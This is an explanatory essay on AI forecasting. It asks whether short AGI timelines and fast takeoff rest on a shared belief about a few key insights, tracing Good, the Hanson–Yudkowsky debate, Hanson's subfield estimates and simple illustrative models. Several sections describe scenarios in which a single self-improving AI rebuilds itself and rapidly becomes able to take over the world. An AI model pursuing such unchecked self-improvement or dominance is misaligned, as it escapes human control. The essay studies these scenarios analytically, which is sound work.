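# Do short AI timelines and fast takeoff rest on the same belief about key insights?

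## Two forecasts and how they could be linked

People who forecast AI progress often make two estimates. The first, called a timeline, is the year in which AI will be able to do essentially all cognitive work as well as a human professional, a level that researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). The second, called takeoff speed, is how quickly AI will go from near or below human ability to at or above it.

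Any AGI timeline is compatible with any takeoff speed. AGI could arrive in 2080 and lead to vastly superhuman systems within a month, or it could arrive in 2028 and then improve slowly for decades. Yet many people who expect AGI soon also seem to expect it to become far superhuman quickly afterwards, and many who expect it late seem to expect a slow transition. The reason for this pattern affects how far to trust such forecasts. If both forecasts rest on a single belief, evidence against that belief weakens both, and their agreement isn't evidence for either.

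### What the date and the speed measure

What counts as a "short" timeline has changed over time. Ajeya Cotra published a widely used forecast of AI timelines in 2020. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, she recalls that a decade before she wrote it, expecting AGI in 20 years counted as a short timeline. Now even people who doubt that AI threatens human survival often expect AGI within five or ten years.

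The date also depends heavily on the milestone. In a 2023 survey of AI academics (cited in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, 2025), the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. For this reason, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely stopped using the term AGI and forecasts narrower milestones, such as the point at which AI can replace all the programmers at an AI company.

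Takeoff speed is measured between two milestones, so it leaves even more room for confusion. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson started from AI that is below human level but already hugely important. He chose this earlier starting point because he thought the larger disagreement was about the period between it and human-level AI. His post summarizing the report's main takeaways, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, contains estimates for several pairs of milestones.

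| Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Davidson's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy | AI could readily do 100% of them | About a 50% chance of under 3 years |
| AI could readily do 20% of AI research and development | AI could readily do 100% of it | About 30% for under 3 years, 70% for under 10 |
| AGI exists | Superintelligence exists | Probably under 1 year |
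| AI actually does 20% of economic tasks | AI actually does more than 95% of them | About 10 years, if the AI is aligned with human aims |

All four rows describe the same expected future. Davidson thinks AI will automate AI research before it automates the rest of the economy, so a takeoff measured from the automation of research starts earlier and lasts longer. Deployment takes longest because companies adopt new technology slowly, workers resist it, and people hesitate to hand decisions to machines. A reader who saw only the third row would conclude that Davidson expects a fast takeoff, but might conclude the opposite from the last row alone.

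The choice of milestones can also create a link between timelines and takeoff speed, whatever forecasters believe about AI. Imagine a forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2036. If she defines AGI as AI that can do all cognitive work, she dates it to 2035 and her takeoff lasts one year. If she defines it as a very capable office assistant, she dates it to 2029 and her takeoff lasts seven years. Cotra thinks people with the very shortest timelines do tend to have a weaker form of AGI in mind, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer. A comparison that lets each person use their own definition of AGI will therefore understate how often short timelines and fast takeoff go together. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, avoids this problem by defining its milestones in a modelling note (METR, 2026). It uses "timelines" for the time until AI can automate coding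 or match the best human researchers, and "takeoff" for the time from AI that matches those researchers to superintelligence.

Loose wording can also make the two forecasts look more closely linked than they are. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the blogger Raemon admits to having long understood "slow takeoff" as a claim about calendar time, close to what people now call long timelines. A survey respondent who makes that mistake will treat questions about timelines and takeoff as the same question and give matching answers.

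Speed also differs from continuity, which is whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, points out that very rapid progress can follow a predictable curve. Davidson gives about a 15% chance to a takeoff of under a year without any jump. A fast takeoff therefore does not prove that someone made a sudden discovery.

### Three explanations and how to test them

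If the pairing still holds once everyone uses the same definitions, three main explanations could account for it, and they predict different things.

People may infer one forecast from the other. For example, someone who expects AI to transform the economy gradually over the ten years before AGI, and sees that the transformation has not begun, will conclude that AGI is more than ten years away. Such inferences need not link short timelines with fast takeoff. If weaker systems become useful early, they can speed up AI research, and a gradual takeoff is then a reason to expect AGI sooner.

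Alternatively, both forecasts may follow separately from a shared premise. Four premises are serious candidates:

- General intelligence depends on a few key insights, each of which would by itself supply a large part of the ability still missing, so that one discovery could bring AGI early and carry AI far past it.
- Training difficulty is low, which means that AGI needs comparatively little computation and that developers will both reach it early and move quickly through the levels just below it.
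- Bottlenecks are weak, so that a shortage of computing hardware or slow experiments will do little to hold back AI systems that contribute to research, either before AGI or after it.
- Returns to intelligence are high, in the sense that a somewhat more intelligent system achieves a great deal more, and modest technical progress is enough both to reach AGI and to leave it behind.

Alternatively, reasoning about AI may have little to do with why people hold both forecasts. People who feel alarmed may give the alarming answer to every question, and members of a group may adopt the group's opinions as a set. Like a shared premise, mood and group membership can lead people to hold both forecasts, but they give no one a reason to believe either.

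In political science, *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) distinguished two ways a person's beliefs can be linked. Static constraint is how well an observer can predict one of the person's beliefs from another. Dynamic constraint is the chance that a change in one belief forces a change in another. The observation that people pair short AI timelines with fast takeoff concerns static constraint, while the claim that they infer one forecast from the other concerns dynamic constraint.

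Converse also thought that logic ties fewer beliefs together than psychology does, and psychology fewer than society. A few broad convictions can hold many specific opinions together, much as a shared premise would. But only a few people assemble beliefs into a system, and everyone else receives them in "packages". Raemon's history of the term "slow takeoff" gives a possible example. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term, and he happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and a later AGI. Readers who adopted both views from him would hold them together without having inferred one from the other.

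Dividing forecasters by whether they accept a premise can test whether it links their forecasts of date and speed. If the premise fully explains the link, date and speed will not be correlated within either group. If people infer one forecast from the other, or a mood influences both, some correlation will remain.

Testing whether people infer one belief from another requires an experiment. Coppock and Green (2020) explain how this works in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* The experimenter gives a random selection of people information that bears directly on issue A but not on issue B, then measures opinion on both. If only opinion on A changes, those people were not connecting the issues. If both change, the result is harder to interpret, because the information may have affected opinion on B directly after all. In Coppock and Green's experiments on ordinary citizens and political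 elites, opinion on the targeted issue shifted while opinion on related issues moved little or not at all, even among elites whose views correlated strongly. They suggest that elites may hold matching opinions partly because other people scold them for inconsistency. Forecasts have more logical structure than policy preferences, so the finding may not carry over to AI, but it shows that a strong correlation is weak evidence of an inference.

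News that bears on only one forecast is hard to find in AI. An impressive new model may change people's minds about the date, the speed and the premise together. A law that froze large training runs for five years would be a better test, because it would delay AGI without teaching anyone how many insights AGI needs. Forecasters who also changed their takeoff estimate would be inferring takeoff speed from the date. They might argue that chips would pile up during the freeze and create a hardware overhang, which is computing power already in place beyond what a newly found algorithm needs. (CeSIA notes the reply that chip makers would produce less if data centres stopped buying.) This inference runs from a later date to a faster takeoff, the reverse of the usual pairing.

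*Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger, 2022) proposed testing for general pessimism by asking people questions that have no plausible connection to each other. If people who expect AGI soon and a fast takeoff also give the gloomiest estimates about pandemics or sea levels, then temperament explains part of the link between the two AI forecasts. A negative result would not rule out a social explanation, because a group can pass on a set of opinions about AI and nothing else. Converse also distinguished knowing that two ideas go together from knowing why, and the first is easy without the second. A forecaster who cannot explain why an early date and a fast takeoff go together has probably picked up the link from other people.

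Asking people related questions may change their answers. Converse describes an experiment by McGuire, who scattered the parts of several syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students without pointing out that they were related. The students contradicted themselves less when they answered the same questionnaire a week later. Forecasters who have to give a date and a speed side by side, year after year, may likewise start to link the two.

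### An invented example

A made-up example shows how strongly a shared premise alone can link the two forecasts. Of 1,000 forecasters, half accept some premise about AI. Among those who accept it, 80% expect short timelines and 80% expect fast takeoff. The two answers are independent within this group, so knowing one doesn't help to guess the other. Among those who reject the premise, both figures are 20%, and the answers are again independent.

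| | Accept the premise | Reject the premise | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, fast takeoff | 320 | 20 | 340 |
| Short timeline, slow takeoff | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Long timeline, fast takeoff | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Long timeline, slow takeoff | 20 | 320 | 340 |

Overall, half of the forecasters expect short timelines and half expect fast takeoff. If the answers were unrelated, 25% would hold both views, but 34% do. Of the 500 people with short timelines, 340 (68%) expect fast takeoff. The usual correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no answers is the difference between 34% and 25%, divided by the largest value that difference could take here, which is also 25%. This gives 0.36. Within each half of the group, the same calculation gives zero. The example assumes that nobody infers takeoff speed from their timeline or lets their mood affect their answers.

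The premise has to strongly affect both forecasts to produce this correlation. It raises the share who expect short timelines and the share who expect fast takeoff by 60 percentage points each, and in this symmetrical case the correlation is 0.6 times 0.6, or 0.36. If the premise raised each share only from 40% to 60%, the correlation would be 0.2 times 0.2, or 0.04, which few surveys could detect.

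The test can also easily give a misleading result if forecasters misunderstand the question about the premise. If one in ten on each side ticked the wrong box, a correlation of about 0.17 would remain within each group. An analyst could mistake this correlation for an inference link or a mood, when it came from a badly worded question. Real premises about AI are vaguer than a yes-or-no question, so we should expect some leftover correlation even if the shared premise fully explains why the forecasts are correlated.

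### Across people and inside one person

The correlation discussed so far is across people. Those who expect AGI earlier also tend to expect a faster takeoff. A single forecaster's own probabilities can also be correlated. She may think takeoff will be fast if AGI comes by 2030 and slow if it comes in 2050. Either kind of correlation can exist without the other. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes a study in which more fearful people avoided more, but some individuals showed no such link over time and a few showed the opposite one. Brandt and Morgan (2022), in *Between-Person Methods Provide Limited Insight About Within-Person Belief Systems*, warn that a survey taken at one moment cannot separate variation between people from variation within a person.

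In the invented example, a forecaster who is certain that the premise is true, or certain that it is false, has no correlation between date and speed in her own probabilities. A forecaster who gives the premise even odds has the same correlation as the whole group. She puts 34% on short timelines with fast takeoff, and if she learned that AGI was coming soon, she would raise her probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 68%, because the news would make the premise more likely. A shared premise can therefore look like an inference link in the forecasts of anyone who is unsure about it.

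Actual forecasts contain correlations of this inner kind. The AI Futures Project runs its model many times with different assumptions. In 17% of all runs, AI research after full automation accelerates at least as sharply as in the group's earlier, more aggressive takeoff model. Among runs that produce a superhuman coder in 2027, the figure is 35%. This is partly because some assumptions strengthen the effect of automation both before and after that milestone. But the modellers also chose to link how fast AI improves at coding to how fast it improves at research judgement, so the correlation partly reflects a belief they built into the model. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* also predicts a slower takeoff if full automation of AI research comes only around 2045 than if it comes early.

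Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the AI Futures model, doubts that its correlation between AGI timelines and takeoff speed has the right sign. Part of him thinks that a late AGI would bring an extremely fast takeoff, because vast computing power would have built up by then and the first methods to succeed would use it inefficiently.

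## 1965 to 2013: Good, Hanson and Yudkowsky on how many insights AI needs

The British statistician I. J. Good made both forecasts in a single paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and that it would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

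Good argued for the two forecasts separately. He based his date mostly on hardware and money. He expected that by about 1980 large computers would run at a billion pulses per second, and people working closely with machines would achieve results impressive enough to attract large grants. He also thought designers could manage without a full theory of thought. The machine would probably contain a huge artificial neural network (a web of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells) that learned from reward and punishment, much as a child does, so its builders would not have to solve every problem about meaning first. They would reach the right design by successive approximation, as scientists usually do.

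His argument for the explosion was much shorter. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities can design better machines than people can, and those machines can design better ones still. This doesn't explain how engineers would get from a machine of ordinary human ability to an ultraintelligent one. Good guessed that if they could build the first, they could probably build the second for twice the price.

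Neither of Good's forecasts depends on a belief that a few key insights are missing. The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against his reasons for expecting one by then. This does not affect his argument for an intelligence explosion, which does not depend on when the machine arrives.

### Self-improving AI and shared tools

The number of missing insights became a central issue when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argued in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, and again in person in 2011. The institute collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that rapidly improves its own abilities.

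Yudkowsky credited Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion, and tried to explain why nothing like it had happened before. He started from what he called optimization, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Natural selection does this when it produces a cat, and engineers do it when they design a car. In both cases the process stays almost the same while its products get better. A cat is far more complicated than natural selection, but cats do not make natural selection work any better. Scientists build on earlier science, but with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had.

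Exceptions are rare, and Yudkowsky thinks they mark the great epochs of history. The evolution of sex changed how natural selection itself works, because it allowed selection to combine genes from different parents. Writing and science changed how people think, although only shallowly compared with a redesigned brain. An AI that could rewrite its own source code would be an exception of a much more thorough kind, since each improvement would produce a better designer for the next one. (Good had sketched a similar hierarchy in a lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). A machine learns by improving its procedure for a task, and "learning of type II" improves the procedure for making those improvements.)

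Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a wheelbarrow. A labourer who pushes it at a constant speed *c* covers a distance *x* = *ct* in time *t*, which is a straight line on a graph. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, the distance grows exponentially. He expected a similar change when the curves that fit the history of evolution and science were applied to an AI that puts much of its effort into improving itself. Below some threshold of ability the AI would get almost nowhere, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, and above it the AI would improve explosively. A smooth, moderate takeoff would require the curves to fall within a narrow range between these outcomes, which he thought unlikely.

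Hanson approached the same question through the history of technology. He imagined a company called UberTool that owns a set of tools, each useful for improving the others. UberTool plans to improve its tools in private until it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this strong start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed.

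Hanson doubted that Engelbart had failed because he lacked a few key insights. He thought it would have made little difference even if Engelbart had travelled through time to see a demonstration of modern software. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. A small team that works in secret cuts itself off from that community. Hanson thought a small team of AI minds, or a single one, would be cut off in the same way.

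Hanson then listed conditions under which the best competitor in an industry gets far ahead of the rest. He said results vary more when quality depends on a few crucial choices, which he called "lumpy design", and less when information leaks, competitors share standards, or firms need each other's products. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added items of his own. He paid most attention to how differently competitors are designed, how much each success helps with the next, and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He believed these factors explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

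Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on the number of insights than people might assume from their reputations. In a post summarizing their positions, Hanson listed as common ground that programmers could build AI on "a few big and lots of little insights". In 2008 they disagreed more about what an AI could do with its own improvements.

Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the process that produces improvements matter most, the largest accelerations in the past should coincide with such changes, but he found a poor match. Perhaps two of the five main events in the early fossil record involved a change of that kind. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. Scientific ways of thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect. Hanson guessed that industry took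 off only when the economy was large and dense enough to support networks of specialists. He concluded that an AI able to change its own design might still lack the wisdom to change it usefully.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing, because population and economic output can miss real improvements in design. In his example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy displaces the old kind, and the forest ends up with fewer wolves. He preferred to measure how fast new adaptations replace old ones, but he had no data on this. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he needed something else to connect them to.

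That complaint is fair, and it should lower anyone's confidence in Yudkowsky's theory. But every acceleration Hanson examined came from natural selection or from people with ordinary human brains. History contains no example of a mind that could thoroughly redesign itself, so a poor match with the past is weak evidence about how such a mind would fare.

### Chimpanzees, humans and culture

Yudkowsky needed evidence that better minds do not become prohibitively hard to design, and he looked for it in human evolution. The two parts of his argument support different premises.

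One part of the argument compares people with chimpanzees. Most animals achieve only a narrow range of things. A beaver cannot work out how to build a hive, and what a cat learns is lost when it dies. People invent an enormous range of things and build on earlier inventions. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design. This advantage does not come mainly from good methods, since nobody could turn chimpanzees into scientists by telling them to test their ideas by experiment. Chimpanzees are our close relatives, so a fairly small difference in brain design seems to have made a vast difference in achievement. If that difference in design consists of a few architectural features, programmers who discovered the equivalent features might produce a similar gain in their software's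 abilities in a short time. This version of the argument supports the premise that general intelligence depends on key insights.

The other part concerns the pace of evolution. Critics had asked what would happen if each equal gain in intelligence required exponentially more redesign. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and did not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each gain. This argument doesn't depend on the number of insights. It is about returns to intelligence in improving AI, so it would work just as well if human intelligence had come from ten thousand tiny genetic changes.

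The claim about pace is much weaker than the comparison with chimpanzees, which rests on an obvious fact. Yudkowsky gave no measurement of how much intelligence our ancestors gained in each period. Even if the gains were steady up to the human level, researchers trying to build AI beyond that level would be searching among designs that evolution never reached, where good ones might be scarcer. Yudkowsky himself called the argument reasoning by analogy, suited at best to qualitative predictions.

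Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that whoever first achieved an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger part of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. Soon afterwards, Hanson published his own account, *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011), and wrote there that the key issue was "how chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Architecture here means the general design of a mind, as opposed to its content, the particular things it knows.

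In the scenario Hanson argued against, many powerful architectural insights remain undiscovered, and a mind must be rebuilt to use them, so ordinary people cannot benefit. One team finds such an insight and builds an AI around it. This AI then looks for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams combined, rebuilds itself around each one, and becomes extremely good at thinking in general. Within a few weeks, it goes from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world. Hanson did not count the speed of computer chips or the ease of editing software as insights, because every competing team would have those advantages.

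According to Hanson, Yudkowsky gave six reasons to think that such insights exist, including that humans completely dominate chimpanzees and that no chimpanzee can work as a scientist. Hanson replied that the main human advantage was culture, the ability to accumulate insights and pass them on. Chimpanzees have some culture too, but language made human culture more precise and easier to transmit, and free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. He also thought that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and large ones afterwards. Two species with similar brains could therefore end up very far apart if only one crossed that threshold.

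The culture argument also explains why chimpanzees never caught up. When farming and industry spread, latecomers still gained a great deal because they could copy the pioneers or trade with them, but chimpanzees could do neither. Chimpanzees cannot be scientists, but Hanson pointed out that people with low IQs cannot work at the top levels of society either, and that there is no reason to think those people lack some special piece of architecture. Chimpanzees are clever enough for many simple jobs, but like most animals they will not take orders.

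Hanson's reply weakens the inference from chimpanzees to key insights, because it shows how a huge gap in achievement could arise without a correspondingly large gap in general thinking ability. It does not remove the discontinuity altogether. On his account a modest biological change, probably connected with language, still had enormous consequences once it crossed a threshold, and AI could have thresholds of its own. (Paul Christiano later gave a different reply, about what evolution had been selecting for.)

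Yudkowsky's argument from IQ also concerned architecture. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, which suggests that some common feature of the brain improves all thinking at once. Hanson offered three other explanations:

- People tend to have children with partners of similar ability, so genes that help with different tasks end up in the same families.
- Skill at one task may help with other tasks.
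- Brains may differ in some overall chemical resource on which every kind of thinking draws.

All three would produce the correlation even if everyone's brain had the same architecture.

Yudkowsky's remaining reasons were less important. He pointed to the many systematic errors in human reasoning as signs that a better design is possible. Hanson replied that any mind must give up some accuracy to save time and energy, and that cheaper computing will improve accuracy without any new insight. Yudkowsky cited the invention of science, which brought progress in many fields at once. Hanson thought that science had needed a large enough community of people communicating with each other, but no change in their brains. Yudkowsky also noted that researchers who aim at general intelligence concentrate on architecture. Hanson answered that they are a small group, and that the great majority of AI researchers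 spend their time collecting small insights.

Hanson then gave his own reasons for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare. Research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and an invention that improved nearly every mental task would be far broader than most. Older AI researchers told him that new architectures almost always rearrange old ones. Recent successes, such as IBM's Watson program winning a television quiz, seemed to him to come from combining many small contributions and from hardware cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

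The most interesting person Hanson cited was Doug Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, the AI program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of content, since a mind that knows more can learn faster. He went on to build CYC, a large store of everyday knowledge. Hanson admitted that CYC did not learn fast either, but suggested that it might still have too little content, or have it in the wrong format. The second possibility weakens Hanson's case, because if the right format determines whether a program learns, finding that format looks a lot like an architectural insight.

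The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. Hanson put little weight on this result because he thought people with unusual opinions usually win such debates.

### What the two men said about dates

The 2011 motion did not address when AI would arrive. Yudkowsky had explained in a 2008 post, "The Weak Inside View", why he avoided such predictions. He used to extrapolate Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to the date when computers would match the brain. He stopped because a program that doesn't copy the brain's algorithms may need a very different amount of hardware, and because cleverer designers need less of it. If so, nobody can predict the date of AGI from a hardware trend without knowing how good the algorithms will be.

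He was nearly as unwilling to put numbers on speed. He would say that progress should accelerate at some point, but not that a doubling time should fall by half. He most firmly defended the conditional prediction that technology should advance faster if better-designed minds running a million times faster took over from human engineers. This prediction is equally compatible with expecting AGI in 2030 or in 2100.

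Hanson, not Yudkowsky, described Yudkowsky as forecasting both short timelines and a fast takeoff. He asked Yudkowsky to explain the analysis that made hand-coded AI (software written by programmers, not a copy of a human brain) likely "in the next few decades", and likely to be one machine suddenly able to take over the world. In another post, he wrote that they agreed machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century. In the replies that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted under those two posts, Yudkowsky neither accepts nor disputes these dates. On this evidence, Yudkowsky was committed to a fast takeoff and, at most, to AI probably arriving by about 2108.

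Yudkowsky was also less committed to a fast takeoff than his reputation suggests. Hanson said they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Someone could hold either view and still consider a sudden takeover unlikely.

Hanson was much more willing to give dates, but they referred to several different events.

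| Event | Hanson's estimate | What he based it on |
|---|---|---|
| Next large jump in the growth rate of the economy | Perhaps already overdue in 2008, and substantially overdue within a century | The spacing of earlier jumps: animal brains, humans, farming and industry |
| Emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain | About two to six decades from 2008 | Projections of technical trends |
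| Human-level AI by ordinary research | At least a century from 2012, and perhaps many centuries | Researchers' reports of progress in their own subfields |

An emulation of a capable professional could do that person's cognitive work, so it would count as AGI in the sense used here. Hanson's 2008 timeline for AGI was therefore about 2028 to 2068, which is not especially long. He expected a century or more only for AI built without copying a brain.

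Hanson expected the world as a whole to change extremely fast, though he rejected the idea that one project would leave everyone else behind. He thought that the next jump in growth would take a few years at most, and that the world economy would then double every week to every month. At one doubling a month, an economy grows about 4,000-fold in a year. He gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the historical pattern behind this forecast would fail. Citing him as the standard example of long timelines with slow takeoff is therefore misleading, because it combines his date for ordinary AI research with his doubts about a single dominant project.

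### Hanson's estimate from subfields

Hanson explained his longest estimate in *AI Progress Estimate* (Hanson, 2012). He had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he attended a conference on the use of probability in AI. He estimated that in twenty years the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Later that year Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Murray Shanahan gave 10% for knowledge representation, the study of how programs store facts.

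At 10% every twenty years, the remaining 90% would take another 180 years, and at 5%, the remaining 95% would take 380. Hanson concluded more loosely that it would probably take at least a century at current rates.

The result depends heavily on which subfields count. Claire Cardie reported 20% progress in language processing, which implies about 80 more years, while Wendy Hall reported less than 1% in computer-assisted training, which implies roughly 2,000. Boi Faltings said that programs in his area, constraint satisfaction, had already passed human ability twenty years earlier. To get a single date from such answers, the forecasting group AI Impacts had to assume in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, though nobody knows whether that is right.

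The assumption of steady progress also became harder to defend as Hanson collected more answers. When AI Impacts summarized his results in *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, only one researcher had reported any acceleration. By July 2016, Hanson's own list included four who had, and three of them said it had happened in the previous few years. Henry Kautz, for example, reported a noticeable acceleration in language over the previous five years.

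Researchers who were asked directly for a date estimated thirty or forty years, far less than the reports of progress implied. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out this conflict in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015). She suggested that Hanson's sample might have happened to include slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress. He had few respondents, met by chance at conferences and workshops, so neither explanation is easy to dismiss.

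Hanson's century-long estimate and his doubts about a runaway AI share the premise that AI needs many small insights, though he does not state it in the post. When a researcher says that her subfield has covered 5% of the distance, she is treating the rest as more of the same kind of work. If one discovery could supply most of what is missing, progress over the last twenty years would be a poor guide to the next twenty. Asking about each subfield separately also treats intelligence as a collection of skills that advance independently, which is close to Hanson's view that ability consists mostly of content. The belief in many small insights also supports his claim that no team will suddenly pull far ahead.

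Hanson's forecast of a century came from the slow pace that his colleagues reported, not from this premise. If they had reported getting 40% of the way to human-level AI in twenty years, the same method would have put it only 30 years after 2012. Hanson could still have believed that thousands of small insights were needed, and he would then have held a short timeline while rejecting a runaway AI.

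Both of Hanson's conclusions also depended on the opinions of older AI researchers. Those who told him that progress was slow belonged to the generation he cited in 2011 for the claim that new architectures only rearrange old ones. In 2008 he described his general approach as applying standard methods to unusual topics, and said he accepted at face value the view of most old AI researchers that success was many decades off. Yudkowsky instead relied on abstractions he had worked out himself. So trust in experienced researchers and past trends could have pushed Hanson towards a late date and away from a sudden takeover, even if he had never counted insights.

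### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

After the 2011 debate, a reader commented under Hanson's post that chunky insights might not be necessary. The first AI to surpass the best human AI researcher might produce ten or a hundred times as many insights per week as that person, and small insights at that rate could be enough to put the AI's owners far ahead.

Yudkowsky took up the underlying question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a technical report reprinted in the debate volume. An AI reinvests when it uses its mental work to make itself more intelligent, for instance by finding better algorithms or designing faster hardware. The return is the additional mental work it can then do, some of which it can reinvest. He proposed that each side in the debate write down its assumed return as a mathematical curve and state which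 curves it believes history has ruled out. These claims could then be checked against the historical record, such as the progress of chess programs, as Hanson had demanded.

A made-up example shows why the return can be high without any key insight. Suppose an AI does all the research on its own design, and each improvement it finds makes that research 0.1% faster. If it finds the first thousand improvements in twelve months, its research will then be about 2.7 times as fast (1.001 to the power of 1,000). The pace after that depends on how much harder the next thousand are to find.

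| Work needed for each thousand, compared with the thousand before | Months for the first, second and third thousand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 12, 4.4, 1.6 | Progress explodes |
| 2.7 times as much | 12, 12, 12 | Research speed grows 2.7-fold each year |
| 5 times as much | 12, 22, 41 | Progress slows down |

In the top row, the waiting times shrink so quickly that their total never exceeds 19 months, however many improvements the AI makes. Real research would hit a limit before then, such as a chip shortage or the time experiments take. All three rows contain the same kind of insight, and no single insight matters much. The outcome depends on whether the AI's research speeds up faster than the remaining problems get harder.

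A forecaster can therefore agree with Hanson that AI needs thousands of small insights and still expect it to go quickly from human level to far beyond it. Hanson's point about sharing would partly hold. If small insights leak between projects, many teams might go through the explosion together, and no single team would take over the world. That would still be a fast takeoff by the definition used here.

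The example starts when the AI takes over all the research, and the returns after that point do not affect when that happens. High returns can affect the date only if AI systems are already doing part of the research. In that case, a forecaster who believes returns are high has a reason to expect AGI sooner and a shorter time from AGI to something far more capable.

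## 2010 to 2018: what missing insights imply for dates

Even if Yudkowsky was right in 2011 that researchers need only a few more insights into the architecture of thinking, AGI is not necessarily close, because the date also depends on how often researchers find such insights.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, thought that important ideas were missing and would not commit to a date for human-level AI. Asked in a set of slides when it would arrive, McCarthy (2004) answered, "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He had no doubt that people would build it eventually, but he did not expect them to do so with computers a thousand times faster, more facts of the same kind in CYC, or bigger neural networks. He thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas, and he warned that his own were probably not enough.

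### How long a few insights can take

A simple illustrative model shows how someone could believe that a few insights are missing and still give such a wide range of dates. Suppose that *n* insights are missing and that each supplies 1/*n* of the missing ability. They arrive at random, one at a time, at an average rate of *r* per year. AGI arrives with the last one, after an average wait of *n*/*r* years.

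If *n* insights are missing, the chance of AGI within *T* years is the chance that at least *n* arrive in that time. If insights arrive at an average rate of *r* per year, the average number in *T* years is *m* = *rT*. The chance of AGI is then 1 − e^(−*m*) when one insight is missing and 1 − e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*) when two are. Each further missing insight adds a term inside the bracket, first *m*²/2, then *m*³/6, and so on. At one insight every eight years, *m* is 1.25 over ten years, so the chance is 71% with one missing insight and 36% with two.

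| Insights missing | Average time to find each | Average wait for AGI | Chance of AGI within 10 years | Share of the gap filled by the last insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 years | 8 years | 71% | 100% |
| 2 | 8 years | 16 years | 36% | 50% |
| 5 | 8 years | 40 years | 1% | 20% |
| 2 | 40 years | 80 years | 3% | 50% |
| 20 | 6 months | 10 years | 53% | 5% |

The first three rows support the idea that key insights link the two forecasts. At a fixed rate of discovery, fewer missing insights mean both an earlier AGI and a bigger jump at the end. The last two rows show the opposite pattern. Two missing insights give a late date and a big jump if discoveries are rare, while twenty give an early date and a smooth approach if discoveries are frequent.

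Forecasters have good reason to doubt that the rate would stay the same. A single discovery that supplied half of the missing ability would be much larger than what AI researchers find in an ordinary year, and larger discoveries are presumably rarer. If they are rarer in exact proportion to their size, the average wait for AGI doesn't depend on the number of insights.

The number of missing insights would still affect how uncertain the date is. If the average wait for AGI is 40 years in every case, one missing insight gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives between 4 and 92 years from now. For five insights the same range is 19 to 64 years, and for twenty it is 29 to 52, because lucky and unlucky waits tend to cancel out. So a forecaster who comes to believe in a single key insight should put more probability on both very early and very late dates. McCarthy's range is about what this model would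 give for one missing insight with an average wait of 150 years, which would arrive between 5 and 500 years from now about 93% of the time.

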